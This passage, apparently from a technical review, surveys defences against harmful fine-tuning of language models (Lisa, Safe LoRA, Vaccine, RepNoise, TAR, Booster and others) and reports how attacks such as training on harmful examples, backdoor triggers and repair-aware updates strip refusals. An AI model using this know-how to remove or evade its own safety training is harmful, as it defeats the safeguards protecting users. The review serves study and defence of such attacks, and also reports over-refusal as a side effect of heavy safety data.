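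In May 2026, Microsoft added reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, with restricted access. In this method, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Microsoft also hosts the training of open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At the end of October, its *AI on Azure 101* still presented fine-tuning as a normal choice for a new project.

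In May 2026, Sawers reported that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through its Vertex AI service and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Not all of the providers in the 2024 policy brief, therefore, had followed OpenAI in withdrawing fine-tuning.

Some of these services let customers control more than the data, contrary to the usual assumption. OpenAI had expanded its simple 2023 service by adding preference training and, in December 2024, reinforcement fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues list attacks using each of these types of training. A screen that reads target answers is poorly suited to reinforcement fine-tuning, because the model writes its own answers and the customer influences training largely through the grader.

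The cloud company Together AI gives customers more freedom. In its *Together Post-Training*, customers write the training loop (the program that decides how each batch changes the weights) for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and they own the resulting model. A host that allows this can still inspect data and close accounts, but it cannot rely on a defence that requires a particular learning rate or an extra term in the training objective. Screening also protects an open-weight model less than a closed one, because a customer rejected by the host can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

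## Defences during and after fine-tuning

Many of the low-compute defences that researchers proposed between 2023 and 2026 change the customer's data, the training objective, the prompt or the finished weights. They work only if the defender controls the training run or at least its output. A hosted provider normally has this control, as does a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own product and wants it to keep refusing harmful requests. Someone who downloads a model to remove its refusals can leave the defence out.

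### Adding safety examples

The simplest defence is to add some refusals to the training data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a month before the October findings. They started from pretrained LLaMA and Falcon models, which had not learned to refuse, so they tested how many safety examples it would take to create refusals rather than protect existing ones. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions to 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, and paired the harmful ones with safe answers, mostly refusals, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

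Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the team checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, about 2 to 5% of the data, made the answers much less harmful and barely changed the model's scores on general tests. But too many safety examples caused over-refusal. When given 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds, the model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them as if they were harmful.

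Other researchers then used the same examples as a defence, called SafeInstr, by mixing them into a customer's dataset. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) added ten to 100 harmful examples, which reduced the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat, measured by keyword matching, from 95.8% to 1.2%. When they added about ten to the 50,000 records of Alpaca, the rate fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. This second test was rather unfair to SafeInstr, because 3% of Alpaca would have been about 1,500 examples.

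Adding more safety examples still protects mainly against requests that resemble them. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K's school mathematics problems together with all 2,483 of Bianchi's safety examples. The model then refused nearly every direct harmful request. They also had GPT-4 write 100 requests that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. The original model complied with at most four of these. Depending on the prompt format, it complied with 12 to 14 after fine-tuning with the safety examples and 22 to 41 after fine-tuning without them.

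### Balancing the customer's task against safety

Mixing leaves it to chance how strongly the two kinds of data pull on the model. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, separated them. Their first version alternated between blocks of training on safety data and blocks on the customer's data. It helped little when the provider spent only 100 of every 1,000 steps on safety, probably because the weights drifted too far during the long customer blocks. Lisa adds a penalty for drifting. With $f$ for the loss on the safety data, $h$ for the loss on the customer's data and $w_t$ for the weights after cycle $t$, each cycle solves two problems approximately:

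$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \; f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \; h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The penalty is the squared distance from the weights at the end of the previous block, and $\rho$ sets its strength. The team tested Lisa on Llama 2 7B with 5,000 examples, 90% of them film reviews and 10% harmful.

| Method | Harmful score | Film-review accuracy |
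|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.6% | 95.0% |
| Alternation without the penalty | 49.0% | 95.2% |
| Penalty without safety data | 32.3% | 87.3% |
| Lisa | 40.2% | 94.8% |

Most of the protection comes from the penalty, but used alone it keeps the model so close to its starting point that the model learns the task less well. The safety data makes up for that. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean film reviews gave a harmful score of 34.6%, so Lisa removed about two thirds of the increase that the harmful examples caused. A score that high after fine-tuning on clean data also means that the safety training in this experiment was weak from the start.

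Lisa added 8% to the training time. It reduced accuracy more on school mathematics, a harder task, where accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9% while the harmful score fell from 52.3% to 36.8%. Combining Lisa with a moderation filter that screens the data worked better than either alone. Averaged over five proportions of harmful data, from 0.1 to 1, the harmful score was 45.9% with no defence, 39.9% with Lisa, 39.1% with the filter and 34.2% with both. On clean data, Huang and colleagues found almost no difference between Lisa and ordinary fine-tuning, but the SafeTuneBed comparison later found that Lisa made the model less safe.

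Entesari and Fazlyab object to methods that control only the average loss on the safety data, because a good average can hide a few severe failures. Their 2026 method, chance-constrained fine-tuning, limits the share of safety examples that may get noticeably worse. If $\Delta_i$ is the fall in the log probability of safe answer $i$ since fine-tuning began, the share of answers with $\Delta_i > \tau$ must not exceed $\alpha$. They chose $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so at most 5% of the safe answers may lose more than about a tenth of their original probability.

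A count of failures changes in jumps, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The method therefore replaces the count with a smoother quantity that is never smaller:

$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\right) - \alpha \;\le\; 0$$

With the paper's setting of $\beta = 10$, an unchanged answer contributes 0 to the sum, an answer exactly at the limit contributes 1, and an answer that has fallen twice as far contributes 2. At these settings the condition simplifies to $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(\Delta_i, 0) \le 0.005$. This average counts improvements as zero, so a gain on one answer cannot cancel a loss on another, and the condition is strict enough to guarantee the 5% limit.

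At each step, the method works out the ordinary update for the customer's loss $L$ and checks whether it would break the condition. If not, training goes ahead as usual. Otherwise it makes the smallest correction that restores the condition, and moves the weights in the direction

$$d = -\nabla L - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\kappa g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L}{\lVert \nabla g\rVert^2}\right)$$

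They set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate, so the predicted value of $g$ after the step must be at most 0. The predictions come from small batches, so the guarantee is only approximate.

Entesari and Fazlyab report that the method consistently beat seven earlier defences on three models when half of the customer's data was harmful. That is a high proportion, but the harmful examples were plain ones from BeaverTails, which also supplied the 5,000 safe answers used for the constraint and the 700 test questions. The constraint does not cover requests unlike those behind the 5,000 answers, and requests unlike the training examples are where added safety examples failed in Lyu's experiment.

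### Changing the prompt

Lyu and colleagues mainly studied whether a company could protect a model by changing only the prompt template, the text around the user's message. Meta recommended a template for Llama 2 that begins with a safety prompt, a paragraph telling the model to be helpful, honest and safe. Developers normally use the same template during and after fine-tuning, since a mismatch might hurt performance. Lyu and colleagues instead recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it only afterwards, a strategy they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

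They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K and tested it on 400 direct harmful requests from categories in which fine-tuned models tend to fail.

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Mathematics accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |

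Including the safety prompt throughout gave the worst result, although it looked like the cautious choice. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning teaches the model to comply in the format it sees during training, so a safety prompt in that format becomes a cue to comply. Switching to a different safety prompt after training did not solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues later found a similar effect in emergent misalignment, which often reappeared when a prompt resembled the training data.

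The strategy also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the attack success rate was 4.5%, compared with 27.0% when the safety prompt was present throughout. Some damage remained, since the rate with the safety prompt had been 0.75% before fine-tuning. An automated jailbreak succeeded against the protected Llama model in 15% of cases, up from 2% before fine-tuning.

These experiments used only harmless training data. The strategy also depends on the company controlling the text around every request. That is a reasonable assumption for a school's mathematics chatbot, but a customer of a hosted service who can write their own system message could remove the safety prompt.

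### Freezing the weights that matter for refusals

If refusals depend on a small part of the model, the provider could stop the customer's training from changing that part. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, first looked for such a part in Llama 2. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on a refusal, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They picked the weights with high scores for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights in the 7B model raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

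Freezing the important weights protected the model much less than this result would suggest. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on small samples of Alpaca, which contains no harmful requests, and measured the attack success rate by keyword matching.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
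| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Even with two thirds of the weights frozen, 50 examples were enough to undo most of the refusals.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested whole layers instead of scattered weights, on six newer models from four families. The researchers fine-tuned each model on harmful examples with LoRA. They then replaced the attacked model's activations with the original model's, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, refusals returned when they did this at about layer 17. This suggested that the damage lay at or below that layer, so they froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack.

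The original Llama model refused 92 to 96% of harmful requests. After training on 100 harmful examples, it refused at most 1%, whether or not the layers were frozen. Freezing also failed on the other five models. When the team repeated the replacement test on the Llama model with frozen layers, refusals came back only at layer 27 or 28. Training had suppressed them in another way, through the layers that could still change. This experiment supports what Wei's team suspected in 2024 and shows where the new damage occurred.

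Freezing helped when there was little harmful data. The Llama model kept refusing harmful requests after training on 10 harmful examples, but not after 25. With 100 training examples, 5% of them harmful, it still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests and learned the customer's task. With 15% harmful, it refused only 8 to 14%. A provider could therefore use freezing against accidental contamination, but an attacker could get around it by adding more harmful examples.

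These figures count only explicit refusals, so they somewhat understate the benefit. A moderation model rated the answers from all six models as less harmful with freezing. For OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, freezing reduced the share of unsafe answers after the attack from around 90% to between 23% and 63%, but for Llama 3.1 8B the share stayed around 90%. Many of the newly safe answers contained a legal or ethical warning rather than an explicit refusal.

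### Protecting the first words of an answer

Another approach protects particular positions in the answer. He and colleagues had already suggested that safety training works largely through an answer's opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued this in detail in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Xiangyu Qi, the paper's first author, had also led the work on ten-example attacks.

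Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When its answers were forced to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing the first few tokens of an answer, and it seems to do so. The next-token probabilities of the two models differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less later on. When the safety-trained model was given just the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

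Harmful fine-tuning works quickly partly because a model that refuses gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability. Those tokens therefore have the largest loss and gradients, so training changes their probabilities first. In one run on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four updates and 87.9% after six.

Qi and colleagues therefore designed a training loss that makes the opening tokens hard to change. For a target answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training minimises

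$$-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

As in DPO, $p_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $p_\theta$ is the model during it, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta_t$ controls how firmly the loss holds position $t$ in place. The gradient for each token is the ordinary one multiplied by

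$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its original one. At the start $r_t = 1$ and $w_t = 1$, so training begins as usual. Suppose a token becomes ten times as likely as it was. With $\beta_t = 2$, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the multiplier falls to 0.02 and learning almost stops. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value from the sixth token onwards, it is still 0.89. The first token has a middle value of 0.5.

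The table gives results for Llama 2 7B Chat. In the backdoor attack, the model learned to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The rates for this attack are for requests with the trigger.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success rate: ordinary loss | Attack success rate: constrained loss | Task score: ordinary loss | Task score: constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
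| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Backdoor | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

These are very good results for a change to one formula. Google's Gemma 7B gave similar results, without the drop in mathematics accuracy. But all three attacks worked by changing how answers begin, which the loss function prevents, so the results do not show how well it would work against harmful data that leaves the opening words unchanged.

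The other option is to extend safety training to later parts of the answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The model became much more resistant to harmful openings and lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but harmful fine-tuning still undid its safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that, averaged over three models, suppresses unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. It made the models more resistant to harmful openings, but that does not imply resistance to further training.

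### Repairing the finished model

A provider can also let the customer's training run normally and repair the result. Safe LoRA does this without any data or further training. It starts from the difference between the safety-trained and pretrained versions of each weight matrix:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

The columns of $V$ represent directions in which Meta's training moved the model. Hsu and colleagues assume that an update pointing along these directions is safe and that one pointing elsewhere may not be. They therefore project the LoRA update $\Delta W$ onto them, replacing it with $\hat C \Delta W$, where

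$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

They do this only in layers where $\Delta W$ and its projection have low cosine similarity. The formula is odd for square matrices, which Llama 2 7B has in the layers they fine-tuned. The inverse exists only if $V$ is invertible, and then $\hat C$ is the identity matrix and removes nothing. Their main results use a faster substitute, $C = VV^\top / \lVert V \rVert_F$, where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It isn't a true projection, since it favours the directions in which $V$ is large, and it also changes the overall size of the update.

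The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for Llama 2 7B Chat, which scored 1.06 before fine-tuning. Usefulness is an MT-Bench score out of 10, except on the dialogue task, where it is the overlap with reference summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness: LoRA | Harmfulness: Safe LoRA | Usefulness: LoRA | Usefulness: Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.06 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
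| 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.30 | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Alpaca | 2.25 | 1.09 | 5.06 | 5.62 |

The dialogue result is the most informative because the repair had to preserve the summarisation ability the customer wanted. It changed only about 11% of the layers and reduced summary quality by less than a percentage point. When the fine-tuning data was purely harmful, the repair changed every layer and returned the scores almost exactly to those of the original model, which a provider could do more easily by discarding the update.

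The retest by Lee and colleagues included a similar projection on Llama 3.1 8B and a control that only shrank the update by the same amount. The projection restored more refusals than the control after ordinary attacks. It did no better than shrinking the update alone after two attacks designed in anticipation of a repair.

Antidote, a 2024 method from the group behind Lisa, sets weights to zero instead. It runs harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and scores each weight by

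$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ contains the activations that the weight multiplies. A large weight with large inputs contributes a lot to the harmful answers, and Antidote deletes a small share of the weights with the highest scores. The hope is that this works however the damage came about. The difficulty is that harmful answers also need grammar and general knowledge. Wei's team saw the same problem from the other side. When they deleted the weights with the highest scores for refusals, without first setting aside those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, average accuracy fell from 58% to about 35%.

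A third kind of repair relies on the structure of the update. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with a direction and a size. Lee and colleagues removed the two largest pieces from each updated matrix. This restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% on four models, while removing two random directions never raised them above 26%. An attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it completely by adding a term to the training loss that spread the update over many pieces.

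The repair can also remove the improvements that the customer wanted from fine-tuning. In nine tests with mixed data, the team removed just enough pieces to restore refusals. On average, the models kept only 28% of their improvement in word overlap with the reference answers, but 98% of their improvement on a measure based on the probability of those answers.

### Sensitivity to training settings

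Many of these results would change with other training settings, even without a clever attacker. Removing two pieces restored 99% of Llama 3.1 8B's original refusal rate after three epochs, but only 35% after eight. Applying LoRA to all seven adaptable matrices in each layer, instead of just the four attention matrices, reduced the 99% to 74%.

A defence can also look successful because the learning rate was too low for fine-tuning to do much damage. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on harmful examples at a rate of 0.00005, but found that Llama 3 needed a higher rate and used 0.001. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on Alpaca at a normal rate raised its attack success rate by only about 3 percentage points, so they left that experiment out of their results. A learning rate high enough to raise attack success substantially also made the model much less useful.

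A defence can stop working when fine-tuning runs longer. In the Lisa experiments, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with the same harmful ratio and 20 epochs, resulted in five times as many updates. Vaccine, which acts during safety training, lowered the harmful score from 44.7% to 34.6% with 1,000 examples but had no benefit with 5,000, where the score was 51.6% without Vaccine and 52.7% with it. Lisa kept its advantage of about ten points.

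The prompt template can change a result more than some defences do. After the same training on GSM8K, Lyu's models complied with 11.0% of harmful requests in Llama 2's plain chat format and 46.4% in a chat version of the Alpaca format. The choice of test requests also matters, since the model with the plain chat format complied with only 0.3% of AdvBench requests. This may partly explain why He and colleagues found serious damage from 100 GSM8K problems, while Qi's team found almost none when training with the ordinary loss.

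A provider of hosted fine-tuning can fix most of these settings and test its defence at those values. The number of epochs is a partial exception, because OpenAI let customers choose it from the start.

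## Training models in advance to resist

Someone who downloads a model can skip any later defence, so its developer has to build in protection before release. Alignment-stage defences do this by changing the safety training so that the model stays safe whatever training follows. They also appeal to hosted providers, who do the extra work once instead of for every customer.

As in the definition by Rosati's team, the aim is only to make removing the safeguards cost more than the attacker can afford.

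### Raising the attacker's costs

This aim is older than the findings of autumn 2023. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) reviewed existing ways to prevent misuse of powerful models, such as export controls, licences and restricted access, and concluded that these do little once someone has the weights. When the paper was published in August 2023, they could point to Meta's first Llama model, which had leaked online although Meta had given it only to approved users.

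They proposed training a model so that it is no easier to adapt to a harmful task than a network with random weights. For a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ examples, they measured the attacker's advantage as

$$\mathcal{E}^n(\theta) = \max_{f} \mathcal{M}\left(f(\theta, D_n)\right) - \max_{f} \mathcal{M}\left(f(\theta^r, D_n)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $\theta^r$ for random ones, $f$ for a fine-tuning procedure the attacker might try, and $\mathcal{M}$ for the resulting performance on the harmful task. If 50 examples bring an ordinary pretrained model to 80% accuracy and a random network to 60%, the pretrained weights give the attacker a 20-point advantage, which the defence tries to reduce to zero. Henderson's team defined a similar measure for computing time but did not test it.

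The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well, while keeping the model good at a useful task. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the training optimises the outcome of later training. If the harmful task has only two possible answers, a model that always gives the wrong one has a very high loss, but an attacker could get the right answers by swapping the labels. The method therefore fits a small correction to the copy's outputs before measuring its loss.

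The experiment used BERT-tiny, a miniature model for classifying text, and a collection of short professional biographies. The useful task was identifying the person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialized network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings. At every dataset size, the protected model ended up about as bad at identifying gender as a randomly initialized network, but it could still identify professions. A simpler method, which tried to remove information about gender without simulating fine-tuning, had no effect.

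Simulating 16 steps of an attack was enough, even though the attacker could train for up to 1,000. That was encouraging, because simulating long attacks on a large model would take far too much compute. But the defender knew exactly which task to block and had data for it. Blocking harmful answers of every kind is much harder. The training also included the profession task, so the experiment didn't show that the model could still learn other useful tasks. Henderson and colleagues called the work a first step and warned against relying on it too heavily.

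### Stabilising or erasing internal activations

Vaccine, from February 2024, applied the idea of advance protection to Llama 2 without simulating an attack. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, had noticed that fine-tuning changes the activations a model computes for its own safety training data, and that these changes grow with the harmful ratio. They suspected that the changes cause the loss of refusals. Vaccine therefore trains the model to give safe answers even when something disturbs its activations:

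$$\min_{w} \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i;\, w, \epsilon)$$

The $x_i$ are harmful requests and the $y_i$ are safe answers. The disturbance $\epsilon$ changes the activations in every layer, and $\rho$ limits its total size. The inner part of the formula finds the disturbance that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights $w$ to keep the loss low under that disturbance. In practice, each training step makes two passes through the model. The first finds the direction in which changing the activations raises the loss fastest. The second adds a disturbance in that direction and updates the weights.

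The direction of the disturbance affects both harmfulness and accuracy. In one comparison, random noise left the harmful score at 56.0% and reduced film-review accuracy to 73.8%, whereas the calculated disturbance gave 49.0% and 93.6%.

Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8 percentage points compared with ordinary safety training. The largest reduction, from 52.6% to 42.8%, came with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them harmful, while film-review accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the reduction shrank to 3.4 points. These scores are high because the initial safety training was weak. The Vaccine model already scored 43.8% before any fine-tuning, so the encouraging result is that a little harmful data did not make it worse.

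RepNoise, from May 2024, targets the knowledge an attacker would exploit. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argued that ordinary safety training leaves a model's representations of harmful text (the activations it computes while processing that text) largely intact. An attack can then easily bring the harmful behaviour back. They tried to make those representations useless with a loss in three parts:

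$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's general ability. The second measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it removes the structure that later layers could use. The third is the loss on harmful answers, with a minus sign so that training makes those answers less likely. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance among the three terms.

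The team applied RepNoise to Llama 2 7B Chat, then fine-tuned the model on harmful answers from BeaverTails. The table shows the average score from a harmfulness classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Preparation | Before attack | 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
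| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The third row shows that lowering the probability of harmful answers isn't enough by itself. Changing the early layers seems essential. When the team kept the first ten layers fixed while applying RepNoise, even the weakest attack in the table raised the score to 0.73.

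RepNoise only slightly reduced the model's ordinary abilities. MMLU accuracy fell from 46% to 45%, and the model could still learn to convert descriptions of video games into structured records, which the defence in the same group's earlier demonstration had prevented. RepNoise also protected against kinds of harm left out of its training data. When violence was left out, for example, the score after an attack on that subject was at most 0.14.

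All of those categories came from BeaverTails, though, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that defenders are unlikely to have data so similar to the attacker's. They also found that RepNoise could fail when the attack used the 330 requests from Qi's team, and that stronger training could overcome the defense.

### Simulating the attack

Two methods from the summer of 2024 went back to simulating fine-tuning, this time on models with billions of weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, called theirs TAR, for tampering attack resistance. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then solves

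$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\left(\text{attack}(\theta)\right)\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

In each of 750 rounds, the program picks a type of attack and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, giving the weights $\text{attack}(\theta)$. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high if the attack has worked. The program calculates which changes to the attacked weights would reduce this loss and applies them to the original weights. This is an approximation, because tracing the effect of each original weight through all 64 steps would take too much computation. The second term keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.

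The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. Henderson's team had tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa's team did this with Llama 3 8B, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but soon fell again. Maximising entropy instead kept the loss high throughout the attack. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is greatest when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability.

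In the main experiments, the team tried to remove the model's knowledge that could help someone make weapons, which goes further than making the model refuse to share it. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of specialist knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing would score 25%. The post-attack figures are averages over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects, most of which lasted 500 steps.

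| Subject | WMDP accuracy: undefended | WMDP accuracy: TAR before attack | WMDP accuracy: TAR after attack | MMLU accuracy: undefended | MMLU accuracy: TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The best of the four other methods in the comparison, two of which the team had designed, let accuracy on the biology questions recover to 61.3%, so TAR was a large improvement. But TAR lowered the model's MMLU score by an average of 10.6 points, excluding questions related to the blocked subject. A developer would find that hard to accept, since users choose a model largely for its general ability. With a weaker setting of $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, the biology version scored 62.5% on MMLU and, after the attacks, 39.9% on the weapons questions.

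TAR did much less for refusals. In the refusal version, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was a DPO loss that rewarded the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Success at making a model ignorant of a subject is therefore little evidence that a method can make a model keep refusing.

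The protection also depended on which attacks the developer had simulated. An early version of TAR failed against attackers who trained on harmless text and then biology text, which restored accuracy to 58.7%. Adding a short version of this attack to the simulations reduced that to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues saw this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but an open-weight developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Results also varied for attacks using LoRA and unusual learning rates, and those of 1,000-step attacks depended on the order of the training data.

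Booster, from September 2024, simulates only one step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, wanted that step to help the attacker as little as possible. With $f$ for the loss on safe answers and $h$ for the loss on harmful ones, their objective is

$$\min_{w} \; f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

The term in brackets is how much the harmful loss falls after a step of length $\alpha$ in the direction an attacker would take. Dividing the gradient by its length makes every simulated step equally long. To save computation, the method ignores how changing $w$ would alter the direction of the step. Each update then needs three gradients, one for the safe answers and two for the harmful answers, taken before and after the simulated step.

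TAR's objective depends on how the model behaves after an attack, while Booster's depends on how much the attack reduces the harmful loss. A model with a single weight $w$ shows why these objectives can conflict. Let the harmful loss be $h(w) = (w-1)^2$, so that the model gives perfect harmful answers at $w = 1$, and let the step size be 0.1. The developer can release the model at $w = 0$ or $w = -1$.

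| | $w = 0$ | $w = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful loss at release | 1 | 4 |
| Harmful loss after an ordinary gradient step | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Harmful loss after a normalised step | 0.81 | 3.61 |
| Reduction from the normalised step | 0.19 | 0.39 |

If TAR's term is simply the negative of the harmful loss after an ordinary step, it favours $w = -1$, where the loss after that step is still 2.56. Booster's term favours $w = 0$, because the curve is flatter there and its step reduces the loss by only 0.19. In this case $w = -1$ is safer, because an attacker starting there needs seven ordinary steps to get the harmful loss below 0.25, compared with four from $w = 0$.

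Neither term would work alone. The simplified TAR term keeps improving as $w$ goes towards minus infinity, so optimizing it without limit would wreck the model, which is another reason Tamirisa's team used entropy instead. Booster's term gets smaller as $w$ approaches 1, because a model that already gives harmful answers has little left to learn. Booster therefore relies on the safety loss $f$ to keep the refusals in place. The hope is that a real model, unlike this one, has regions where the harmful loss is both high and flat.

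The Booster version of Llama 2 7B started with a fairly low harmful loss, but that loss fell slowly during an attack, which fits the one-weight example. Its harmful score was still much lower than after ordinary safety training. In these tests, 10% of the customer's data was harmful examples and the rest was film reviews.

| Number of fine-tuning examples | Harmful score: ordinary safety training | Harmful score: Booster |
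|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 63.9% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 75.3% | 50.9% |

Booster didn't reduce accuracy on the film reviews, which was 93.2% with 1,000 examples, compared with 93.1% after ordinary training. It worked even better on Qwen2 7B, where the harmful score with 1,000 examples was 1.6%. But when the customer's task was answering general instructions, it reduced the score on Llama 2 only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

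The table also shows that the protection weakens as the attack gets longer. Increasing Booster's simulated step $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the harmful score from 8.3% to 72.4%, far above the score with no defence. But the developer doesn't need much harmful data, since 50 examples were enough to bring the score down to 5.1%.

Huang and colleagues write that alignment-stage defences have a common weakness, in that harmful scores rise with the share of harmful data in the fine-tuning set. Li and colleagues suggest that these defences may also share a limit when attackers adapt to them.

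### Making harmful training ruin the model

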